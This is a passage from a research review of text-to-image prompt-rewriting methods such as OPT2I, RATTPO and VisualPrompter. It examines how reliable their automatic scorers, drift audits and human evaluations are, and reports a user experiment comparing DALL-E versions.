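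The ImageReward and LLMGrader tests don't show that OPT2I overfitted to DSG. They used 64 sentences of about five words, such as "A bird sits on a branch." A generator can usually draw such a scene from the original wording, so the prompt may start with a perfect DSG score of 1. The search includes the original prompt as its first candidate and stops once any prompt reaches that score. Many prompts may therefore have come back unchanged, with no DSG gain that could carry over to the other scorers. Kim and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or how much DSG rose on these sentences.

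ImageReward also responds to more than consistency. An image can show a bird and a branch in the right relation and still look dull. If OPT2I had turned a few unfaithful images into faithful but dull ones, the ImageReward score might hardly change. Diagnosing overfitting would require a large DSG gain alongside a flat result on another measure of faithfulness.

When RATTPO optimized for ImageReward, the average score on HPSv2.1, which also models human preference, rose from 0.260 to 0.279. The two scores use different scales, so these averages don't show what share of the ImageReward gain carried over.

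Mañas and colleagues mainly used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare OPT2I's images with real photographs. FID compares the distribution of features in two collections of images, and a lower value means the collections are more alike. When Llama-2 rewrote prompts for the generator LDM-2.1, FID fell from 34.6 to 33.3 with DSG as the target and stayed at 34.6 with the decomposed CLIPScore as the target.

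FID depends on both realism and variety, so it can stay level when one improves and the other worsens. Precision, which measures how photographic the images look, fell by 2.6 points under DSG and by 10.9 under the decomposed CLIPScore. Recall, which measures variety, rose in most runs. The exceptions were two DSG runs that Mañas and colleagues evaluated with CLIP's image features, where recall fell from 22.8 to 21.7 per cent and from 26.0 to 25.0 per cent.

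These statistics don't compare images with their prompts, so they don't measure whether the images became more faithful. The fall in precision still matters because the original evidence for CLIPScore came mostly from photographs, and a search that moves away from photographs leaves the kind of images on which the score has been checked. Precision fell about four times as much in the search against the decomposed CLIPScore as in the search against DSG.

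### Scoring against the rewritten prompt

Wu and colleagues rescored VisualPrompter, their single-correction method, with CLIPScore, but they compared each image with the rewritten prompt instead of the original. The scores therefore don't directly measure how well the images match the original prompts, and their results for the generator Flux-dev illustrate this problem. NeuroPrompts, BeautifulPrompt and Promptist are trained rewriters.

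| Rewriter | DSG, against original prompt | CLIPScore, against rewritten prompt | Predicted attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 31.58 | 5.77 |
| NeuroPrompts | 75.5 | 24.56 | 6.40 |
| Promptist | 76.9 | 31.49 | 6.25 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 51.5 | 31.35 | 6.48 |
| VisualPrompter | 84.3 | 33.81 | 6.03 |

BeautifulPrompt lost 27.6 points on DSG because, according to Wu and colleagues, it tends to omit critical information. Its CLIPScore hardly changed, since the omitted details were missing from both the image and the text it was compared with. It also scored highest of the five on the automatic measure of image attractiveness, so neither of these two scores revealed the problem.

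NeuroPrompts shows the reverse. It keeps the user's sentence and adds style keywords, so it lost only 3.6 points on DSG, but its CLIPScore fell by 7, perhaps because the keywords name things that CLIP can't detect in an image. VisualPrompter's rise from 31.58 to 33.81 shows that the images matched the rewrites well, but not that they came closer to what the user typed.

Wu and colleagues also tested VisualPrompter on TIFA, an older set of prompts with questions, where it gained an average of 5.5 points across four generators. This test adds prompts but not really a second scorer, because they converted the TIFA questions to the DSG format and the same family of vision models that had diagnosed the faults answered them.

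### Blind spots and exploitation

People looking at the images found the clearest failures in this literature. For the prompt "four teacups surrounding a kettle", the count stayed wrong despite a perfect DSG score. One rewrite, "surround a kettle placed at the center with four teacups", is a faithful paraphrase. The fault lay with the scorer, which either had no question about the number or used a vision model that miscounted.

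This blind spot alone doesn't make the reported gain false. Suppose nine in ten images have the wrong number of cups both before and after the rewriting. The scorer overrates both sets equally, so its error cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. If the cups now surround the kettle and didn't before, that improvement is real. But the search ends at a perfect score with the count still wrong, so the user gets no further help.

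Exploitation requires the scorer's average error to be larger on images from the rewrite than on images from the original prompt, or $B(p) > B(p_0)$ in the notation of the theory section. The teacups could also become an example of this. Placing the kettle in the centre might lead the generator to draw a full ring of six or seven cups, which would satisfy the question about "surrounding" but make the count worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search isn't penalized for worsening things the scorer doesn't measure. Counting the cups in a few hundred images from each prompt would show whether it happened, but Mañas and colleagues give only selected examples.

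Their other example looks much more like exploitation. It shows, in order, each new highest-scoring rewrite of a prompt about a toilet, with its images, from a search against the decomposed CLIPScore. The images match the original prompt increasingly well up to about the sixth prompt in the series, then degenerate, for instance by overemphasizing certain elements, while the score keeps rising. Since OPT2I returns the prompt with the highest score, the user would receive one that produces degenerate images, although the search had already found a better one.

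This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, but here the prompts are readable and the generator is unchanged. It shows that over-optimization can happen even when the text is readable. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because it is one case that the researchers selected and judged by eye. The larger loss of precision under the decomposed CLIPScore suggests that it wasn't an isolated case. DSG offers some protection because its score has a maximum that prompts can reach, whereas the average of several cosines can nearly always go a little higher. Mañas and colleagues conclude that the decomposed score may be useful as feedback for the language model but less suitable for evaluating the result.

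A researcher could also look for changes that questions about the prompt wouldn't reveal. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes *Hindsight Twins*, a method for training image generators on feedback, in which a vision model answers the same four yes/no questions about every image, whatever the prompt, to detect visual styles that nobody requested. A similar check for prompt rewriting might test whether the subject appears in close-up or in warm evening light. If a feature appears in 20 per cent of the original images and 60 per cent of the optimized ones, the search has introduced a stylistic bias that DSG can't detect.

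### What the scorers respond to

*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores more broadly. Its four authors had all worked on OPT2I too. The paper checked CLIPScore, DSG and two other question-based scores, TIFA and VPEval, against a short list of minimum requirements. For example, a consistency score should respond to both the text and the image, and known shortcuts shouldn't be able to raise it. None of the four scores met every requirement.

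The best-known shortcut is yes-bias. Vision models answer "yes" too readily, and "yes" is the right answer to every DSG question. Ross and colleagues point out that a short program that always prints "yes" would get a high score without using any image. They suggest adding questions whose right answer is "no".

For prompt rewriting, however, a uniform yes-bias makes the gain look smaller. Suppose a vision model says "yes" to a fifth of the things that are absent. If the true share of satisfied questions rises from 0.475 to 0.650, the measured share rises from 0.580 to 0.720, a gain of 0.140 instead of 0.175. The bias inflates a gain only when the rewrite makes wrong "yes" answers more likely, as more tomato bouquets would. A uniform bias does inflate the absolute score, which can stop a search before the image is right.

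Ross and colleagues also scored real photographs against their own captions. People wrote these captions while looking at the photographs, so the match should be close to perfect. The photographs averaged only 79.2 on DSG, while images from the best generator averaged 81.5. On Winoground, a set of captions that tests sensitivity to word order, the photographs scored 63.7 and the best generator's images scored 68.4. Ross and colleagues suggest that the photographs score lower because real scenes are denser and contain more information to process.

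If so, an image can score higher because it is easy to read. A photograph of a bike half hidden behind a parked car, with snow only on the saddle, may fit its caption and still get a "no", while a generated bike in the middle of an empty field gets every "yes". A search that compares a hundred rewrites will tend to favour the simpler picture even when both are faithful. Changing the vision model, as Kim and colleagues did, wouldn't expose this, because an uncluttered picture is easier for any model. Some users may prefer such an image, but someone who wants a small bike on a wide pavement could end up with a large one in the centre of the frame.

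Some of the other criticisms matter less for a search. When Ross and colleagues replaced the vision model with a language model that had no access to the images, the question-based scores were only slightly lower. They infer that the vision model may not be strictly necessary. But a model without access to the images gives every image of the same prompt the same score, so it couldn't rank two rewrites. When they paired prompts with random images, all the scores dropped sharply, so the vision models do use the images. The text-only result is better read as a warning that a high DSG score means little until it is compared with the score a text-only model would get.

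Ross and colleagues also found that prompts with more questions scored lower, with rank correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 on MSCOCO captions. This complicates comparisons between benchmarks with long prompts and those with short ones. In a search loop, every rewrite is scored on the same questions, so the number of questions can't favour one rewrite over another. Ross and colleagues' evidence that the scores depend too little on visual information is partly indirect, because the "visual properties" they correlated with the scores, such as how concrete the wording is, came from the prompts' words and not from the images.

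The three question-based scores correlated strongly with each other and only weakly with CLIPScore in most comparisons. Confirming a DSG gain with TIFA is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. CLIPScore is more independent, but shuffling the words of a caption affected it least of the four, so it is poorly suited to checking whether the astronaut is riding the horse or the reverse. The scores most likely to detect errors in relations thus tend to share DSG's weaknesses.

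### GenEval and its drift

The evidence for RePrompt and GenPilot was stronger than for most systems because both improved on GenEval, a benchmark whose scoring they hadn't optimized against. GenEval uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, so its errors should differ from those of a vision-language model. A more recent audit raises doubts about how well the detector works on newer images.

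*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators at inference time, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its own images that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7 per cent) met the requirements. It accepted 29 of the 41 images that GenEval had failed for colour. *EPIC* attributes the disagreement to drift in the evaluator and relies mainly on GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues designed in 2025 to address this problem.

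The audit has weaknesses. It used another model as the judge, not a person. It covered only failures, so it couldn't find images that GenEval had wrongly passed, and a lenient auditor would produce the same result. *EPIC* had also scored lower than two competing methods on the original benchmark, which gave its developers a reason to question the failures.

When an old detector often rejects good images, prompt rewriting can raise the score without making the images more faithful. If RePrompt specifies a high-angle shot for a dog above a cow, the generator may draw the relation correctly for the first time. It may also have drawn it correctly before, in a pose where the detector missed the dog. The GenEval score would rise in both cases, but faithfulness would improve only in the first. The audit's 83.7 per cent doesn't show how RePrompt's gains divide between the two, because RePrompt used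 other generators. People could estimate the split by checking a sample of the images that changed from fail to pass.

A similar question applies to Ye and colleagues' GenPilot. Its two ways of finding faults may correct some of each other's mistakes during the search, but the benchmark used to confirm the result has errors of its own, and a more legible image could score higher because of them.

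### Human raters

Mañas and colleagues call human judgement the most reliable way to evaluate consistency, but they report automatic scores and hand-picked examples. Kim and colleagues also used models for all their image ratings. VisualPrompter has the most detailed human comparison of original and rewritten prompts among these systems.

Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-dev to generate pairs of images, one from the original prompt and one from VisualPrompter's rewrite. Ten annotators each received 50 samples drawn at random from the DSG and TIFA benchmarks. For each pair, they judged which image had better content and which looked better, or called the pair equal. They generally preferred the images from the rewrites on both counts. With Flux-dev, the preference on looks was slight, which Wu and colleagues attributed to that generator's ability to fill in details on its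 own.

These votes are evidence that rewriting prompts does more than raise a vision model's scores. With 500 independent choices, the share of votes for one side would have a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to establish a clear preference. But ten people made all the choices, so they weren't fully independent, and one annotator with unusual taste would account for a tenth of the result.

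Wu and colleagues don't say which prompt the annotators saw, which affects what the result means. For example, one image might show an upright bike on a pavement and another a snow-covered mountain bike lying on a forest path. Annotators who read the original prompt would prefer the second because the bike is lying down. Annotators who read the rewrite would also give it credit for the mountain bike and the forest, neither of which the user asked for. Annotators who saw no prompt could only choose the picture they liked better.

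An image's visual appeal may also have influenced the votes on content. VisualPrompter's style keywords tend to produce attractive pictures, and people may find it hard to mark an ugly image as the better match. Having annotators answer the DSG questions about each image, instead of comparing two, would reduce that influence and give a number on the same scale as the automatic score.

The comparison also lacks a control for redrawing images from the same prompt. In a separate experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1, Wu and colleagues kept every image that the vision model had accepted and redrew the others without changing the prompt. This alone raised the DSG score from 72.1 to 73.8. The full method reached 77.0, so redrawing accounts for about a third of its gain. Human annotators would presumably also prefer some of the redrawn images, but they were not shown any.

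It is hard to say whether the human gains match the score gains. VisualPrompter's DSG gain was larger with Flux-dev than with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a preference share measures only how often one image wins, so an image that gets one more detail right counts the same as one that gets everything right. For looks, the human and automatic evidence at least agree in direction. The automatic attractiveness score rose by 0.36 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.26 with Flux-dev, where the annotators' preference was slight.

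The human evidence for *PromptEnhancer* is harder to use. The paper introduces its experiments as showing that people prefer the improved images, but then reports accuracy figures, without the number of raters or the rating procedure. For the training data, professional annotators looked at images made from several candidate rewrites and picked the rewrite that best fitted the user's intent and gave the best picture, but the "user" was the captioning model. The annotators may have improved the rewrites, but their choices can't test the finished rewriter, because reinforcement learning changed it afterwards.

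A human test of assumption 2 wouldn't need to be large. Raters would see the original prompt and one image at a time, and judge each stated requirement separately, without knowing whether the image came from the original wording, the best blind paraphrase or the optimized rewrite. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of fully matching images, researchers would need nearly 400 images from each source, fewer than a single full OPT2I search generates. Distinguishing RATTPO from the best paraphrase would take many more, because the difference between them is so small.

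Such raters could expose miscounted teacups, tomato bouquets and degenerate images, but they would still accept the mountain bike on the forest path.

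## Text comparisons: what the rewritten prompt changes

A reader who compares the original prompt with the rewrite can immediately see that the language model put the bike in a forest. This comparison needs no images or vision model, so the errors of image scorers can't affect it. But the user receives an image and may never see the rewrite, so a change in the text matters only if it changes the image.

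### An audit for contradictions

For every method in their study, Kim and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge whether each final rewrite had drifted from the original prompt in style, entities, attributes, counts or relations. They did not tell the model which method had produced each rewrite. For the search methods, the final rewrite was the winner of the search. For the trained rewriters Promptist and PAG, it was the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites.

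The table shows how many of the 64 hard PartiPrompts had each kind of drift when DSG was the target. The last column gives the DSG score on held-out seeds, where the original prompts scored 0.475.

| Method | Style | Entity | Attribute | Count | Relation | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 10 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 20 | 0.508 |
| Promptist | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.552 |
| EvoPrompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.614 |
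| OPT2I | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.643 |
| GEPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.590 |
| OPRO | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |
| OPRO with a description of DSG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.649 |
| Best paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.617 |
| RATTPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |

The judge found entity drift in 37.5 per cent of PAG's rewrites and 15.6 per cent of Promptist's, compared with 1.6 per cent for OPT2I and none for RATTPO. In one published example of this drift, Promptist's rewrite of the prompt about the raccoon with a cane and a garbage bag keeps the raccoon's formal clothes and the cane, but leaves out the garbage bag and adds "Trending on artstation".

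PAG's score rose by 0.033 even though more than a third of its rewrites had lost or changed an entity. This is partly because PAG had 16 attempts per prompt, with DSG used to choose among them. The prompts were also hard. Before optimization, their images earned less than half of the possible DSG points, so some omissions did not lower the score. If the generator never draws the garbage bag, the questions about the bag already score 0, and a rewrite without the bag loses nothing. It may even score higher if the shorter description helps the generator draw the raccoon. Scoring against the original prompt therefore penalizes an omission only when the generator could otherwise have drawn the missing thing.

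RATTPO and blind paraphrasing both had clean records, so this result does little to set RATTPO apart. All seven search methods used the same language model, and none drifted on more than two prompts in any column. The audit mainly shows that a 2026 language model can follow an instruction to preserve the stated meaning, with or without a sophisticated search.

The true rate could also be above zero, even with no cases in 64. If 4.6 per cent of RATTPO's rewrites contained entity drift, a sample of 64 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker for some columns, because the judge could answer "not applicable" when the original prompt didn't specify an element, and Kim and colleagues counted that answer as no drift. If only 16 prompts had stated a number, for example, zero cases of count drift would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per cent.

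This matters even more for the second set of prompts, 64 sentences of about five words that the methods optimized for ImageReward. A sentence such as "A bird sits on a branch" names no style, so it can't show style drift under the judge's rules, and it contains little else for a rewrite to contradict. RATTPO again had no drift of any kind, and PAG's worst result was attribute drift in four prompts.

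### What the judge lets through

The audit defines drift narrowly. Under the judge's instructions, a rewrite drifts in entities, attributes or style if it removes or contradicts something stated in the original prompt. A rewrite may omit counts and relations as long as it doesn't imply something incompatible with them. "Teacups surrounding a kettle" would therefore pass as a rewrite of "four teacups surrounding a kettle", even though it omits the number of cups.

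The instructions are also inconsistent. They define removing an entity or attribute as drift, but end with a general rule to answer "no" when a requirement is "merely underspecified without contradiction". A judge could therefore label the missing garbage bag either way. If the judge sometimes followed the general rule, the numbers for PAG and Promptist are too low.

The user asked for a raccoon holding a garbage bag, but in OPRO's rewrite the raccoon "holds a cane beside a bulky garbage bag", so a generator could reasonably put the bag on the ground. The judge reported no relation drift in any of OPRO's rewrites, so it apparently didn't count this change as drift. Kim and colleagues write that the judge's findings on Promptist agree with their own manual inspection, but they don't report how often people and the judge agreed on individual prompts.

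Additions don't count as drift if they are compatible with the original prompt. Promptist rewrote "A car drives on a road" as digital art by Greg Rutkowski and Thomas Kinkade. The user had named no style, so this contradicted nothing, and Promptist's style drift on the five-word sentences was zero.

This rule exists because a judge with two texts can check whether one contradicts the other, but not whether the user would object to a painting. As a result, the audit can't test the fourth assumption, that additions are harmless. OPT2I discourages additions and RATTPO is designed to find them, yet the audit gives both methods almost the same result.

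### A stricter filter on training data

A broader definition can give a very different number. *PromptEnhancer* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter training data for its rewriter, discarding examples in which the rewrite had departed from the prompt's meaning, lost information or become incoherent. The filter rejected nearly 39 per cent of the examples, reducing them from 1,000,000 to 611,921. Gemini had also written these rewrites, and had been instructed to keep to the original sentence.

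The 39 per cent figure combines three faults, and the paper doesn't give a separate number for each, so it isn't a drift rate. Some examples may also have failed because of their written reasoning rather than the rewrite, and the filter itself could be too strict or too lenient. The figure is still a reason for caution about the zeros in the other audit, because this filter rejected examples for losing information, while Kim and colleagues' judge could overlook a missing number or relation.

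The developers applied the filter only to training data, so its results don't show how often the finished rewriter departs from a prompt. Running the same filter on the finished rewriter's output would measure this.

### When the text is wrong and the image is right

Both checks treat a contradiction in the text as a fault, which is usually right but can be wrong when the generator tends to draw the wrong number of objects. Suppose the prompt "four teacups surrounding a kettle" gives four cups on 30 per cent of seeds and three on most of the others. A rewrite that asks for five might give four cups on half of the seeds. The judge would mark the rewrite as count drift even though it gives the user the right picture more often.

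A search loop that scores against the original prompt would choose this rewrite if its scorer can count. Whether the loop should be allowed to choose it depends on what the rewrite is for. The odd wording does no harm if the rewrite is only an instruction to one particular generator, but a later version that counts correctly would draw five cups every time. A user who sees the rewrite might also think the system misunderstood her.

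One of EvoPrompt's 64 rewrites had count drift. It could be a trick of this kind or a plain mistake, because the judge never saw the images and Kim and colleagues don't show the case. The opposite mismatch, where the rewrite doesn't contradict the original prompt but the image still misses part of it, is far more common in their data. The judge found no contradictions in RATTPO's rewrites, yet their images missed about a third of the possible DSG points. To tell a useful contradiction from a harmful one, a researcher would need to label the text and have people check the image.

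### A car on a road

Additions are harder to assess, because neither text contradicts the other. RATTPO's rewrite of "A car drives on a road" for ImageReward expands the prompt from six words to 27, making the car a cream-colored classic and adding olive trees and lavender. It keeps the car, the road and the driving, so under the judge's rules nothing has drifted.

One can defend this rewrite because it fills in details the user left open. A picture of a car on a road has to show some kind of car in some kind of place. If the rewritten prompt doesn't specify them, the image will show the generator's defaults, which may be duller without being any closer to what the user wants. Someone who types six words may well expect the system to supply the rest, and if she dislikes lavender, she can say so in her next prompt.

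The rewrite can also be seen as taking a choice away from her. New seeds will no longer give her much variety, as with the bike in the forest. If she wanted a plain picture for a road-safety leaflet, she would have to work out why olive trees keep appearing, which is difficult if she can't see the rewrite. The landscape also isn't based on anything known about her, because a search against ImageReward finds one that suits the average taste.

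Which description fits depends on the picture the user had in mind, which can't be determined from the two texts alone. But a service could give her detailed pictures and still leave the choice of landscape to her. In RATTPO's hypotheses for this prompt, the language model was instructed to explore different environments across its rewrites, so the search had probably already produced images of several kinds of road before returning one. The service could show the user one image from each of four high-scoring rewrites with different settings, without generating any more images.

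One could also count additions by running the program that generates DSG questions on the rewrite and counting the questions that the original prompt doesn't support. For the car prompt, these would include whether the car is cream-colored and whether there are olive trees. Counting new words is simpler but less reliable, because a paraphrase can use new words without adding anything. About 81 per cent of the words in the Mediterranean rewrite don't occur in the original, but neither do 50 per cent of the words in OPRO's paraphrase, "A car journeys down the road".

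### Why rewrites go beyond the correction

Prompt rewriters tend to add scenery even when that isn't their purpose. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* studies image generators that learn from a vision-language model, called the critic, which finds faults in an image and writes an improved prompt. In its main example, the user asks for "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. The critic's new prompt describes a family of four brown monkeys sitting on a mossy log in golden sunset light.

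For all 1,341 usable faults that the critic found in the first round of training across three generators, the corrected phrase was identical to the phrase in the original prompt. Where the correction was "four", for example, the user had already written "four". Inserting the correction therefore reproduces the prompt that had just failed, so a rewrite has to change something else to have any effect. The critic expanded prompts with a median length of 10 words to between 22 and 25 words. It added words about setting or lighting in 59 to 74 per cent of its revisions, depending on the generator.

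Mañas and colleagues found that the prompts produced by OPT2I's search loop often emphasize elements missing from the first images, either by describing them in more detail or by moving them to the start of the prompt. Reordering adds nothing to the request, so when it is enough, a rewrite can help without making any choices for the user.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* separates the correction from the rest of the rewrite by looking at its effect inside the generator. Let $v(p)$ be the direction in which the generator would move a given noisy image under the prompt $p$. Let $p_0'$ and $p'$ be the original prompt and the rewrite with the faulty detail in place of the correct one, so that both now ask for three monkeys. The total effect of rewriting is then

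$$v(p) - v(p_0) = \underbrace{[v(p) - v(p')]}_{\text{correction, critic's words}} - \underbrace{[v(p_0) - v(p_0')]}_{\text{correction, user's words}} + \underbrace{[v(p') - v(p_0')]}_{\text{rewrite drift}}.$$

The first two brackets each measure the difference between asking for four monkeys and asking for three. They have opposite signs, so they largely cancel if the generator responds to the number similarly in both texts. The last bracket compares two descriptions of the same faulty image, one with the log and the sunset and one without. It contains every change the critic made except the correction.

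The measurements mostly fit this account. On 1,146 faulty images from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the total effect pointed in roughly the same direction as the drift, with a median cosine between 0.47 and 0.70 depending on the amount of noise. In the noisiest steps, where the generator settles the layout, only 5.7 per cent of the total effect (measured by its squared length) lay along the correction. The fit is weaker for a third generator, FLUX.2-klein, where the correction accounted for about a fifth of the effect at most noise levels, and its share fell to 3.1 per cent only when the image was almost pure noise.

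The formula shows how much of a rewrite's effect comes from its new wording, but it doesn't separate helpful details from decoration, so "drift" isn't a measure of harm. For example, the horse's legs around the astronaut's body would count as drift, although they seem to be what made that rewrite work.

### Putting the drift back

To see what the drift does, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the correction alone, then added the drift back in increasing amounts. They did this with the ordinary critic and with one instructed to describe every scene as lit by a golden sunset. The consistency score is a geometric mean over questions about the prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100, so one failed requirement can lower it sharply.

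| Weight of the drift | Consistency, ordinary critic | Plain backgrounds | Consistency, sunset critic | Sunset-lit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 62.2% | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| 0 (correction only) | 30.7 | 76.2% | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.1 | 63.6% | 28.2 | 95.4% |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 46.8% | 23.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.0 | 26.5 | 53.1% | 16.0 | 99.6% |

With the sunset critic, a little drift was enough to put nearly every picture in evening light. None of the questions covered lighting, so the score didn't penalize the sunsets directly. Consistency still fell, and at the highest weight it was lower than before training. The additions seem to have competed with what the user had asked for.

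With the ordinary critic, consistency fell more slowly, and the drop from 30.7 to 30.1 is within the variation between training runs. The change in backgrounds is clearer. Plain backgrounds became less common as the drift increased, except in the last row, where the two runs diverged in behavior. Training on the correction alone made plain backgrounds more common than in the untrained generator.

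These results come from changing the generator's weights over six rounds, which lets a habit build up. Habits don't build up this way in a loop that rewrites prompts for an unchanged generator. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tests prompt rewriting on a smaller scale with another generator, Qwen-Image-2512. The critic revised the prompts of faulty images once, and the generator drew the images again. With the ordinary critic, the results barely changed, with plain backgrounds going from 21.0 to 20.3 per cent of images and sunset light from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent. With the sunset critic, 64.9 per cent of the images had sunset light.

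So a rewriter that consistently makes the same kind of change to prompts can affect most of a user's images in the same way, even without training. The ordinary critic often added settings and lighting, but these presumably varied enough between prompts that the averages did not change.

One remedy is to ask for fewer additions, but the evidence is mixed on whether this lowers scores. When the researchers limited the critic's revisions of prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to emphasis words such as "clearly", plain backgrounds stayed near their original level. But a generator trained directly on the revised prompts scored 19.5, no better than before training, compared with 21.4 when the critic rewrote the whole scene. In the search experiments of Kim and colleagues, however, telling OPRO to add only details that make the request recognizable did not lower its scores. A search can try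 160 restrained rewrites and keep one that works, while the critic gets one attempt per image. Restraint may therefore avoid lowering scores mainly in systems that can search through many rewrites.

### Variety and stereotypes

An average over many prompts can hide a loss of variety for one user. This limits what we can conclude from both the finding that an ordinary critic hardly changed the backgrounds and the rise in recall that Mañas and colleagues measured for OPT2I. A better comparison would take perhaps 50 images from one original prompt and 50 from its rewrite, and count the different settings in each batch.

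Mañas and colleagues point out that, like prompt rewriting, generating many images and keeping the most consistent ones reduces diversity considerably. A user who keeps her prompt fixed and selects images with a strict scorer could therefore lose variety, though she could still look through the rejected images.

The loss is more serious when the unstated detail concerns a person. If a prompt asks for "a nurse" and the rewriter always writes "a young woman in blue scrubs", the images can't show a man or an older woman, even if the generator would have drawn one from the original prompt on some seeds. Neither DSG nor the drift judge would penalize this.

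*PromptEnhancer* includes a similar example in the instructions that teach Gemini how to reason about a prompt. In this sample, the user wants a young woman with ski goggles and a red snowboard, in front of the capital of China and its national flower. The sample first calls her a "young woman", then describes her as East Asian, about 20 years old, with long brown wavy hair. The sample omits the user's prompt, so the user may have asked for all of these details. If not, the sample shows the model how to guess a person's ethnicity from the scenery, and a rewriter trained on such reasoning could make the same guess for everyone.

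Rewriting could also make images more varied than the original prompt does. If a generator draws nearly every nurse as a young woman, a rewriter could specify a different age and sex each time, but it would have to write a new prompt for every image. OPT2I and RATTPO return only the highest-scoring prompt, so whatever person it describes will appear in every image the user makes from it.

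## A randomized experiment with users who had a target image

Researchers can test whether rewriting a prompt serves a user's intent by giving her a target image to reproduce. Without a target, they can't tell from the original prompt and its rewrite whether a user who asks for a car on a road would welcome olive trees. Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran an experiment with target images in December 2023, with 2,059 paid participants from the website Prolific, and reported it in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026). Each person wrote prompts to try to reproduce one of 15 images. The target served as the intent, so the researchers could judge whether hidden rewriting helped by measuring how close the generated images came to it.

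### How the experiment worked

The targets came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. Participants saw the target beside their earlier prompts and images, and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three systems:

- **DALL-E 2**, an older OpenAI generator, received the prompt as typed.
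- **DALL-E 3 with rewriting** received a version from GPT-4, which typically added detail. This was the default in OpenAI's interface for programmers.
- **DALL-E 3 "verbatim"** used the same interface, but a hidden instruction before each prompt told GPT-4 to leave the wording alone.

Participants didn't know which system they had or that their prompts might be changed. The analysis covers the 1,893 people who completed the task properly, about 630 per system, and 18,560 of their prompts.

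For each prompt, Jahani and colleagues generated ten images and averaged the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings and the target's. Because the score compares the generated images with the target image, a rewrite that adds a forest can lower it if the target has no forest. The main comparison also averages over each participant's first ten prompts instead of picking the best one, which avoids selection error. To check CLIP, Jahani and colleagues repeated the analyses with DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to agree better with human perception, and reached the same conclusions.

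### What the rewriting cost

When DALL-E 3 received users' prompts verbatim, its images were closer to the target than DALL-E 2's by 0.0164 (95 per cent interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). Rewriting the prompts reduced this lead to 0.0069, a loss of 58 per cent (reported 95 per cent interval 40 to 76 per cent).

That interval looks too narrow. The lead of 0.0069 has a p-value of 0.042, so its 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero. A lead of zero would mean rewriting had removed the whole advantage, so the interval for the loss should reach almost to 100 per cent. A rough recalculation from the published figures, assuming three groups of equal size, gives a range from about 20 per cent to nearly 100. The evidence that rewriting did harm is still good, but the size of the harm is uncertain. It was also modest in absolute terms, at about 0.11 standard deviations of DALL-E 3's full advantage of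 0.19.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the paper, repeats the comparison with scores standardized for each target. Participants with rewriting had better best attempts than those with DALL-E 2, but their first attempts and averages were not detectably better. Verbatim DALL-E 3 beat both other systems on all three measures, under both CLIP and DreamSim.

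Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't suit the task. The preprint includes some participants' prompts but none of GPT-4's versions, and it gives no count of contradictions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the loss came from contradictions and how much from unrequested additions.

The participants' prompts show how details added by GPT-4 could make an image less like the target. One target shows a blond woman in a surgical mask holding a red shopping basket. A participant asked for "a stock photo of a woman holding a basket of groceries during the pandemic" and added that she should wear black gloves. If GPT-4 had supplied dark hair and a wicker basket, the image would still have fitted the prompt but matched the target less closely. Another participant specified the blond hair, the mask, the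 white T-shirt and the red basket, which left much less to guess. That prompt produced the closest match of the three printed for this target.

### Did hidden rewriting stop people from learning?

Rewriting could also harm users by obscuring how the generator responds to their prompts. A user who adds "red" and gets a different woman in a different shop may think the word caused a change that came from the rewriting. Jahani and colleagues warn that hidden rewriting can limit what users discover about a system.

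This can't be the whole explanation for the loss, because verbatim DALL-E 3 was already ahead of the rewritten version on the first attempt, before participants had seen any response to learn from. It may still have added to the loss later. Verbatim DALL-E 3's fitted lead over DALL-E 2 grew from about 0.013 on the first attempt to 0.022 on the tenth. Jahani and colleagues don't report a similar trend for the rewritten version, which would show whether its users fell further behind.

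In the reported results, participants improved from their first attempt to their best on every system, and the amount of improvement did not differ consistently between systems. This is weak evidence about learning, because the best of ten prompts will usually beat the first even if the participant writes all ten at random.

### Better generator or better prompts?

People using verbatim DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer than those of DALL-E 2 users. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words probably added descriptive detail. To measure how much this detail helped, Jahani and colleagues sent prompts written for one generator to the other.

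Let $Q_{ab}$ be the average similarity to the target when prompts written by users of DALL-E $a$ go to DALL-E $b$. The total gain splits into two parts:

$$Q_{33} - Q_{22} = \underbrace{(Q_{23} - Q_{22})}_{\text{better generator}} + \underbrace{(Q_{33} - Q_{23})}_{\text{adapted prompts}}.$$

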